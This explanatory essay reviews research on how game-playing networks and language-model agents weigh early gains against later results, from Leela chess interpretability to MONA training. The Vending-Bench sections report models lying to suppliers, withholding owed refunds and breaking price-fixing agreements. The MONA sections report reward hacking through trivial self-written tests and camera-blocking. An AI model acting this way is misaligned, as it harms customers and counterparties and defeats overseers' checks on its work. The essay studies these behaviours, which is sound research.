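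## What happens inside a game-playing network when look-ahead and habit disagree

When a chess program plays a timid move and misses a win, it may have failed to find the win, or found it and passed it over. Researchers can't tell which from the move alone, but they sometimes can by examining the activity inside the program's network. Most of this work has used Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine that combines a neural network with an AlphaZero-style search. The researchers switched off the search and studied the policy, which picks a move after a single pass through the network's 15 layers.

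### Look-ahead without a search

Even without search, Leela's policy is rated above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It could in principle play this well using only many rules of thumb. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether it also works out future moves. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4.

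The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them at every layer. For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela no longer favoured the original solution. They chose changes that hardly affected the weaker network, since a simple rule of thumb would probably miss them too. They ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced the numbers for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. If Leela chooses the knight move without looking ahead, replacing the numbers for h4, where the rook will land later, should make little difference.

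Replacing the numbers for the square of the player's second move in layer 10 made a large difference, lowering the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are a move's probability divided by the total probability of all other moves. A drop of 1.88 divides the odds by about 6.6, which would take a move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the squares of the first and second moves, replacing the numbers for the most influential square lowered the log-odds by only 0.55.

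Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network, with 4,096 connections between pairs of squares, that carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Cutting only the connection between those two squares lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. They then trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's internal activity, and it identified the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

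These results come from puzzles that Leela solved and that have a single best line, and the researchers don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. But in 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a piece that the player has sacrificed. Leela's policy can therefore choose a move that immediately loses a piece, without any outside search.

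*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines. The network held some information about moves up to the seventh half-move, the player's own fourth move, but the probe's accuracy fell with distance and was low by the seventh. Future moves also mattered more in some types of position than in others. In puzzles with two about equally good lines, disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, so it seems to compare alternatives. Cruz couldn't determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

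### Solutions that disappear before the output

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines what happens to a solution after the network has found it. Normally, only the last layer's numbers go to the output stage, which turns them into a probability for each legal move. The researchers switched off the later layers' contributions and sent each earlier layer's result to the same output stage, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They didn't train anything to make these readings, so the readings had no built-in tendency to agree with the final answer.

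The readings make sense as chess. When they played a tournament against each other, their ratings rose across the network's layers, numbered 0 to 14, from 351 before the first layer to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 at the output. Readings from early layers tend to favour captures, and those from later layers include more complicated ideas.

In some puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They applied the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 positions in which the network missed the first move of the winning line but could find the rest.

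Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3 per cent involved a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material fell below its starting level at some point in the winning line. In 68.3 per cent, the network chose a quiet move instead. The 87.3 per cent figure partly reflects the filters, which favour puzzles with sacrifices. In an unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles, which gives a fairer comparison, 57 per cent of forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, against 26 per cent of solved ones. The network therefore plays many sacrifices correctly, but is more likely to lose the solution when a puzzle involves one.

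### A rook for a queen

In one forgotten puzzle, White can capture on g7 with a rook, giving check. Black takes the rook, and White then takes Black's queen on h4. By the usual piece values, White gives up five points and gains at least nine. The table shows the probability of each of three moves at different layers.

| Layer | Rook takes on g7 (correct) | Queen takes on a7 | King to f1 |
|---|---|---|---|
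| 0 | 53.0% | 27.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 35.0% | 52.4% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 80.7% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| 13 | 50.8% | 2.2% | 30.4% |
| 14 (output) | 31.6% | 0.3% | 53.0% |

The king move has almost no support until layer 12 and then overtakes the sacrifice in the last layer. It is a bad move according to Leela's own value function, which gives White a 0.9 per cent chance of winning, compared with 99.5 per cent after the rook sacrifice.

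The same comparison favours the correct move in 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The researchers got these figures by playing each move on the board and running the network again on the new position, so they don't show that the network rates the sacrifice as winning while it is choosing. In the original position of the rook puzzle, the value function gives White a 20.0 per cent chance of winning. Across all the forgotten puzzles, its average estimate of the chance of winning rises from 21.6 per cent before the correct move to 75.6 per cent after it.

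The low estimate makes sense if the value function predicts how the game will go with Leela's policy choosing the moves. It should then satisfy:

V(s) = sum over moves m of π(m | s) × V(s after m)

Here π(m | s) is the probability that the policy gives move m in position s. For the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0 per cent, close to the direct estimate of 21.6 per cent. Wentworth's version of the equation uses the best next move instead of an average over all moves, and by that standard the estimates are much too low. The value function has learned to allow for the policy's mistakes, so its estimates provide no warning when the policy is about to make one.

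### Whether the middle layers had looked ahead

A middle layer can rank the right move first for a poor reason. In the rook puzzle, layer 0 already gives the sacrifice a probability of 53 per cent, long before the layers where Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead. Early layers tend to favour captures, and the sacrifice is a capture, as are 77.9 per cent of the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles. In some of these puzzles, the network may therefore have first favoured the right move because of one rule of thumb, then dropped it because of another.

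Sandmann and colleagues checked this by repeating the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the player's second move again mattered much more than most others, and a probe could identify that move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent for solved puzzles. They then took 2,068 puzzles in which the network showed signs of look-ahead and still ranked the correct move first at layer 13, and cut the connection that carries information back from the second move. The correct move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of them. When they cut the other 4,095 connections instead, it lost first place in only 9.8 per cent.

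Also cutting a similar connection in the next layer raised the figure from 29.9 to 44.4 per cent. Both figures are minimums, because the same information can travel by other routes. They are good evidence that look-ahead kept the correct move in first place in many of these puzzles before the final output ranked another move above it. In the remaining puzzles, a preference for captures or checks may have been enough to put the correct move first.

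### Steering against safe play

To find out what displaced the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8's measures of king safety and threats. They calculated how much, on average, the moves favoured at each layer would change these measures. In the early and middle layers, the favoured moves tended to threaten the opponent and expose the opponent's king. In the last few layers, they tended more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

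The researchers then calculated which change in the network's activity would make it give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added that change to every square at layer 13. They set the size of the change using the general set of 10,000 puzzles. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. Random changes to the activity helped much less.

This shows that caution contributes to the mistakes, but the steering also helped the network solve puzzles that no layer had solved. In the general set, the steered network solved 519 more puzzles and lost 129 that it had solved before. The gains included 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved. Those rates imply that roughly 235 of the 519 were of the second kind. A bolder network will do better on puzzles in general, since the solution is often a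 sacrifice or an attack.

In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still on top halfway through the last layer, before that layer's final step. Steering as early as layer 2 also recovered many forgotten puzzles, but about three-quarters of the improvement in the correct move's log-odds appeared only in the last layer. Steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening a late correction towards safety. The researchers haven't worked out how the network makes that correction. They found forgotten puzzles in several other versions of Leela, but ran these causal tests on only one network.

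The habit most likely comes from training. Leela's policy, like AlphaZero's, learns to match the moves that its search tries most often. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its tries went to the correct move. The training target would therefore have rewarded the sacrifice, but these positions probably never came up in training. The network had learned to play cautious moves from positions where they were usually right.

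### What outside search corrects

With its normal search back on, Leela recovers nearly all the forgotten puzzles. The table shows how often it plays the correct first move at each limit on the number of positions it can examine. In the last column, the search uses suggestions from layer 13 instead of the output.

| Positions examined | Suggestions from the output | Suggestions from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
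| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first figure is zero by definition, because an engine that examines one position plays the policy's top move. The search then improves quickly because the value function is usually right as soon as the sacrifice is on the board. In the rook puzzle, the policy still gives the capture on g7 a probability of 31.6 per cent, so the search soon tries it. After one try, the value function puts the chance of winning at 99.5 per cent.

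KataGo's trouble with rings of stones in Go was much harder to correct by searching, because its value function kept rating a doomed ring as safe for many moves. How much look-ahead an agent needs to override a bad habit therefore depends on how soon its value function reflects the better result. The few forgotten puzzles that Leela's training search missed fit this pattern, since in most of them the value function still rated the position after the correct move as losing.

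The search overrides the policy's cautious habit, but the policy still determines which moves the search tries first. With eight positions to examine, Leela therefore solves about 22 percentage points fewer of the forgotten puzzles than it would with suggestions from layer 13. Removing the last layer would be a poor remedy, because layer 13 alone solves only 76.7 per cent of the puzzles that the full policy solves, and in the tournament it was rated about 600 points below the full network. The last layer does more than add caution, so these figures don't measure the value of caution, but they show that the layer's corrections help far more often than they hurt.

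### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

Leela's network has a fixed number of layers, so it can't do more computation on a hard position unless a search runs it again. A recurrent network can be run for longer on a hard position because it keeps a memory and updates it each time it runs. In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) studied such a network. Sokoban players push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible.

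Each level has four boxes. The network gained 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Before step penalties, a network that gets three boxes into place and then becomes stuck scores 3 points, compared with 14 for finishing the level. The box rewards are therefore an interim proxy for finishing.

The training used a discount factor of 0.97. Suppose the network could finish a level in 30 steps, a typical length, and could place one box at step 10 instead of step 20. Placing the box early adds 0.19 to the total discounted reward. The 10 points for finishing are worth 4.0 at the start, so the network should wait if placing the box early raises the risk of ruining the level by more than about 5 percentage points.

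The researchers gave the network extra time to think by showing it the opening position several times before letting it move. Six extra thinking steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent, and more steps brought no further gain. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, it placed the first three boxes later than it did without that time. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report that it placed the fourth box sooner, but this comparison is weak because the network never finished these levels without the extra time, and the averages leave out any box it didn't place.

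In one level, the network without extra thinking time began by pushing a box one square to the right. By the time it had gone back and placed another box, a third could no longer reach its target. It placed the remaining two and then mostly stood still. When given six thinking steps before its first move, it started with a different box and finished the level.

With extra time to think, the network placed every box sooner on average across all levels, because it found shorter solutions. It delayed the early boxes mainly where rushing would have ruined the level, as would an agent that overrode a proxy only when it conflicted with the goal. With the extra time, the network solved 6.9 per cent of levels that it had previously failed, but failed 2.2 per cent that it had previously solved.

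In the levels the network solved only with the extra steps, it had been greedy because it started moving before its plan was good enough. A fixed preference for early boxes over finishing can't explain this, because the extra steps changed neither the network's connections nor the rewards it had learned from.

The network also sometimes takes a small, certain loss to gain time to improve its plan. It walks in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps, and loses 0.1 points for each step. When the researchers gave it six thinking steps at the start, about three-quarters of these early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that lost fewer points for standing still than for moving, and these replaced many of the circles with standing still. On hard levels, the network's plan, as measured by a probe, was less accurate than usual when a circle began and improved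 faster than usual during it.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) showed that a Sokoban network of the same kind forms plans internally and that changing those plans changes what it does. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra thinking time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced how one network builds its plans, although it had been given no planner or model of the game. For each square, the network stores the direction in which it will push a box that reaches that square. It extends the resulting paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and lowers the stored values at obstacles.

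More computation thus had opposite effects in the two games. In Sokoban, running the network again usually improved the plan, and greedy moves became less common. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the last layers replaced a correct move with a habitual one. An agent that computes for longer will override its proxies more reliably only if it uses the extra computation to work out consequences.

### Why caution is not proof of valuing material

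The rook puzzle suggests that Leela rejects sacrifices because they look risky, not because it has come to value its pieces. An agent that wanted material for its own sake, and could see three half-moves ahead, would give up the rook because doing so wins a queen. Moving the king instead is worse for both material and winning.

Leela's value function doesn't treat material as an end either. In another forgotten puzzle, the player can force mate in two by sacrificing the queen. The policy gives the sacrifice a probability of 88 per cent at layer 12 but only 6 per cent at the output. Yet after the move is played, the value function puts the chance of winning at 99.8 per cent, even though the queen is about to be lost.

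The steering results can't show whether the network's caution was a habit or something it valued, because steering against caution would change its moves in either case. The measures that worked best also concerned threats and the opponent's king, not the number of pieces. A habit learned in training explains the results more simply, as with the third boat in the racing example.

The test proposed for the key-collecting agent would also work here, in positions where every sensible move wins. If Leela valued material, it should pursue extra pieces, even by manoeuvres it had rarely used in training. If it were only cautious, it should keep choosing quiet moves.

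## How language-model agents handle early gains on long tasks

A language-model agent usually works in a loop in which the model reads the latest results, writes out some reasoning and chooses an action, such as opening a web page or placing an order. Nothing in this loop makes the model compare what would follow from different actions, so whether it passes up an early gain depends on how well its reasoning accounts for later consequences. Researchers can test the effect of adding a planner to the loop.

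### A tempting first move

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, did this with questions that an agent answers by following links in a database of facts. In an invented example, an agent looking for the country where the composer of *Carmen* was born could go from the opera to Bizet, then Paris, then France. Another link leads from the opera to Spain, where the story is set. That link looks promising because the question asks for a country, but it leads away from the answer. For every question, the researchers supplied facts containing at least one path to the answer, so an agent couldn't fail for lack of information.

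They then looked for traps among the possible first moves. A move was a trap if it scored near the top when judged by itself but put the answer out of reach, or much further away than another move would have. They compared four ways of choosing moves:

- the single-step method takes the move with the highest score;
- beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores;
- short look-ahead adds the score of each move to the score of the best move after it;
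- FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates 16 paths of up to three moves, has the language model rate each path as a whole, and uses the ratings to value the moves along it.

FLARE commits to only one move at a time and then plans again. The table gives averages over three sets of questions.

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Short look-ahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the first move is a trap | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
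| Average step at which the agent first goes wrong | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| How often it still reaches the answer after going wrong | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search took traps more often than the single-step method because it adds up the same misleading scores. The differences in performance disappeared when the researchers forced every method to start with a correct move, and every method failed when they forced it to start with a trap.

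FLARE raised average accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points on each set of questions. The researchers tested it on two sizes of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all released in 2024. They also ran each model in two existing agent programs. In the six resulting comparisons, the smallest model with FLARE scored higher than GPT-4o without it five times and tied once.

The same language model avoided most of the traps when made to compare futures, so it had taken them because it failed to look ahead, not because of a fixed preference for high-scoring moves. But the agent didn't abandon the step-by-step score on its own. FLARE's designers replaced it with a rating of the whole path. That rating is also an interim proxy and covers only three moves, which may be why FLARE still took a trap about one time in six.

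### What the proof assumes

The paper also proves that choosing moves by step-by-step scores can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose move *a* scores higher than move *b*, but *a* leads to no reward and *b* leads to a reward of M on the next step. The agent takes *a* and gets nothing, however large M is. A wider beam doesn't remove the problem. If nine useless moves each score 1 and the good move scores 0, a beam search that keeps the eight highest-scoring moves drops the good one immediately. An agent that looks one step past its first move sees the reward and chooses *b*.

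Look-ahead has the same weakness at a greater distance. If a task lasts H steps, no reward is larger than R, and the agent counts only the next k rewards, there are tasks in which it loses:

R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. In the worst case, every reward lies just beyond the agent's view. In a task of 25 steps with rewards of up to 1, an agent that counts three rewards ahead can then lose 6 in total reward, and one that counts eleven ahead can lose 2.

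The scores in the proof can be unrelated to later rewards, so the proof shows that misleading scores are dangerous, but not that choosing one step at a time is dangerous in itself. An agent that scored steps with a perfect value function could choose one step at a time and never make a mistake.

The paper's broader claim, that reasoning is not planning, depends on treating a model's reasoning as only step-by-step scoring. Leela's chess network shows that training can build some look-ahead into a single pass, and one of the paper's own results suggests that training can supply much of the foresight that FLARE adds from outside. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, a standard agent completed 61.3 per cent of tasks and the same agent with FLARE completed 77.8 per cent. An agent that had learned through reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4 per cent,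 a difference from FLARE of less than one task out of 200.

### Why longer tasks fail

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They extended short tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms.

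With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 93 per cent of the shortest tasks and in 41, 26 and 7 per cent at the next three lengths. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 96 per cent to 26, 11 and 4 per cent. Small, independent mistakes wouldn't cause such a steep drop, because an agent with a 93 per cent chance of completing each of four short tasks would complete all four about 75 per cent of the time.

This may be partly because the robot-arm agents had to write out the whole plan before the arms moved, so they couldn't see that a cube had slipped and try again. As Soares argued, a fixed list of steps is a poor way to get through a long task, so these figures probably understate what the same models could do if they could revise their plans.

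The researchers also had a language model sort the failures into seven types. Planning errors made up 95 per cent of failures with the robot arms, 79 per cent with databases, 75 per cent on websites and 37 per cent in operating systems. The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. But they break the failures down by kind of task and by model, not by length, so the figures don't directly support that conclusion.

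The two models failed in different ways. Running out of memory for earlier events accounted for 18 per cent of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2 per cent of Claude's, while Claude more often misjudged the state of its surroundings. (One caption attributes these figures to two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appears to be a mistake.)

"Planning error" is also a broad label. In one example, a robot arm picks up a cube, then reaches for the next without putting the first down. The agent skipped a step, but not to get an early reward. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* is therefore good evidence that the agents of 2025 planned long tasks badly, but only weak evidence that they did so because they pursued early gains.

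### Do agents make the same mistake every time?

If an agent valued an early gain for its own sake, it should take the gain fairly consistently. A confused agent might take it on one attempt and not on the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, developed a way to measure the difference. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

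Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much the results spread around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose an agent should wait for a later reward. Each attempt scores 1 if the agent waits and 0 if it takes the early gain, so the correct score is always 1.

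| Agent | Average result | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the early gain 9 times in 10 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Takes the early gain once in 10 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

The agent that nearly always waits scores as more "incoherent" than the other, because its few mistakes are exceptions to its usual behaviour. For a single result that is either right or wrong, this version of the measure always equals the success rate.

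Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems and questions about AI safety. For most tasks, the researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question. The models' errors became less consistent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took.

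Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain the link between longer reasoning and less consistent errors. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were less consistent. This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A long argument can lead to more of the available answers than a short one, so the pattern might come from the questions rather than the models. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4.

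Averaging several attempts also helped, because it reduces variance without affecting bias. If the second agent in the table averaged nine attempts, its variance would fall from 0.09 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 90 to 50 per cent. But an agent that has already spent its money usually can't go back and make eight more attempts.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed about the same or fell as models grew, although the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

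The paper originally called its measure "incoherence" and suggested that failures of advanced AI would be more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. An agent with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would get almost the highest possible incoherence score while making hardly any errors. Such an agent could pursue a goal extremely well, including a harmful one.

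The critic also argued that the paper emphasised a minority of its results, since in most of the experiments larger models were about as consistent as smaller ones or more so. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, larger models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions. The critic considered the experiment with imitated optimisation weak evidence as well, because the small networks missed the target through lack of ability, not because they were aiming at something else.

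One of the paper's authors accepted part of this in the comments, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and saying that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence inconsistent and describe the effect of longer reasoning and action as their most robust finding.

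The critic's point about low-error agents doesn't explain away that finding, because the models were also less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest. But the researchers predict in the paper's abstract that advanced AI will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, and their experiments provide little support for that prediction. The experiments used tasks with known right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that consistent errors would dominate if training rewarded the wrong thing, as it did in the boat race.

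A consistent error can also have more than one cause. KataGo repeatedly misjudged rings of stones without valuing them. Measuring consistency can help rule out random confusion, but it can't show whether an error comes from a habit or a value.

### A business that counts only its final balance

A shop has to spend money before it can earn any, and some quick ways to raise its balance may cost it more later. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, studies this with a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the original test, in which agents ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops of irrelevant activity from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection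 with when the model's memory filled up, and they look more like confusion than attempts to make quick money.

Agents start with $500 in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which runs for a simulated year and scores only their final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's description of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, lists dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands among the difficulties. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018 in February 2026, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). By late September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

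Several models withheld refunds or acted dishonestly to increase their balance. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 made false claims to suppliers and mentioned "Refund Avoidance" when it reflected on its year. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5 never lied directly to customers, but it deliberately ignored requests for refunds it owed. It also invented cheaper offers from rival suppliers to get better prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the same bluff by Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and calls it a return to tactics the earlier Opus 4.8 had largely dropped.

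The length of the task can't explain that difference, because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same simulated year. Their training is a more likely cause. A low balance also doesn't show that a model had scruples. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 did badly mainly because it trusted suppliers too much, and that it once paid one that had gone out of business.

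Even a far-sighted agent might refuse a refund to take an early gain. If a refund costs $3 and keeps a customer who brings in 10 cents of profit a day, it pays for itself after 30 days. An agent that cares only about the balance at the end of the year should then pay refunds for the first eleven months and refuse them in the last. If the simulated customers keep buying even without refunds, it should refuse from the start. To tell short-sightedness from calculation, an experimenter would need to know how the customers react and when in the year the agent refused refunds.

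A model that withholds a refund may still value fairness, but give it less weight than the profit it has been told to make. Opus 5's different treatment of customers and suppliers suggests it cared about avoiding some kinds of lies. A final balance doesn't show such limits, so we can't tell from the $15,515 alone how GPT-6 Astra treated its customers.

### Breaking a deal for one good day

Andon Labs also runs a version called Arena, in which several models operate competing machines and can email one another. In July 2026 it tested Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Inc. Russia reports that Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15, and then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the lower price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish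 Opus.

Whether Sol's move was short-sighted depends on what its rivals did next. Suppose the three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them and share the sales equally when their prices are equal. Each machine earns $6.50 a day if all keep the deal. If Sol undercuts the others, it earns $19.20 on the first day, $12.70 more than under the deal. If everyone then settles at $2.14, Sol earns 10 cents a day less than under the deal, so the first-day gain covers 127 days of lower earnings. If the undercutting instead starts a price war that brings the price down to $1.80, Sol earns $3.50 a day less than under the deal and is worse off overall by the fourth day of the war.

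Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus also proposed or joined a price-fixing deal in all six runs while planning to break some of its promises. This behaviour is too regular to be random error, but the counts don't show whether breaking the deals was profitable over the year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports Opus's average of $11,182 alongside the Arena results, but that figure comes from the test in which each model runs its machine alone.

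The researchers regard the examples as anecdotes, not as a reliable ranking of the models' trustworthiness. The models knew they were in a simulation, so an agent might treat the contest as a game in which bluffing is allowed. Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, answers that people can generally tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models can.

### From simulated to real money

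The agents in these business tests are much more capable than those in the earlier studies. FLARE used models released in 2024, and the other two studies used models from 2025. Their failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often current agents fail, since current agents can often finish a day's worth of skilled software work. The traps may still matter, because a harder task can present a stronger model with the same conflict between a good first step and a good final result.

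In Andon Labs' latest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and use real money to try to make a profit from actual customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A business selling same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

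This shows that success in a simulated shop doesn't carry over easily to a real one, but it is a poor test of patience. A new business often needs more than three days to earn back what it spends on advertising. The agents were scored after 77 hours, so they had little reason to invest in later sales, and an agent that spent none of its $1,000 would probably have won.

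## How the length of the training horizon changes what a model trades away

Training, like the 77-hour business test, can give an agent little reason to invest in later results. A model learns to give up an early reward for a later one only if training credits that choice with the later reward. Researchers at Google DeepMind varied how far back this credit reached while keeping the rewards the same, and compared what the models learned.

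### Two training objectives

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They were most concerned about hacks that take several steps, such as blocking a camera now to collect undeserved reward later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the reward that follows it. Under Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), it gets credit only for its immediate result and for how promising it looks to an overseer. At step t, the two methods favour the action with the highest expected value of:

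Ordinary training: r(t) + γr(t + 1) + γ²r(t + 2) + … + γ^(T − t)r(T)

MONA: r(t) + A(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and A(t) is the overseer's approval. The overseer thinks about the future but doesn't observe what the action leads to. An agent trained with MONA can therefore still carry out a long plan if each step looks useful to the overseer. Perfect approval would work like a perfect value function, so the agent would lose nothing by choosing one action at a time.

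### Easy tests and bad code

In the main coding experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another language model gave the tests a score of up to 0.1 for validity and correctness. The code earned up to 1, depending on the share of the tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character. The researchers kept a separate set of better tests to check whether the code really worked.

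With these weights, passing two more tests out of ten is worth more than the entire score for test quality. The table gives an example with invented numbers, leaving out discounting and the length penalty.

| Tests the model writes | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Trivial | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total is higher. MONA scores the tests on the first column alone, so it favours the thorough ones.

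The real models behaved much like this. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting also saved eight characters, worth 0.016. The MONA model's code sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher rewards but code that did worse on the separate tests.

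Signs of the difference appeared earlier in training. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a text. The ordinary model tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences.

The longer horizon led the model to neglect an interim aim, thorough testing, to get a later reward. But passing its own tests was also a proxy, and the model ended up further from what the designers wanted. The MONA result fits Barak and Edelman's prediction that a coding model with short-term training wouldn't rig the tests for its own later work.

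A trivial test can be correct, so it is less obvious why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests too. Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, about this. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the scoring model gave fuller tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions covered only validity and correctness. The team never tried rewarding correctness alone. If trivial and thorough tests had scored the same, MONA would not have trained the model to write one rather than the other. The method therefore needs an overseer whose scores at least slightly favour the better first step.

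MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. Some models wrote code that listed the right answer for each test instead of solving the problem. The experiment was artificial in another way, since the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. Lindner accepted that nobody would build a real coding agent this way.

### Varying the horizon one step at a time

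A task with two steps can't show what happens at intermediate horizons, so Farquhar and colleagues also used a small grid world. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. It gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. This delays the first point, but an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the second point always outweighs the penalty for the extra steps.

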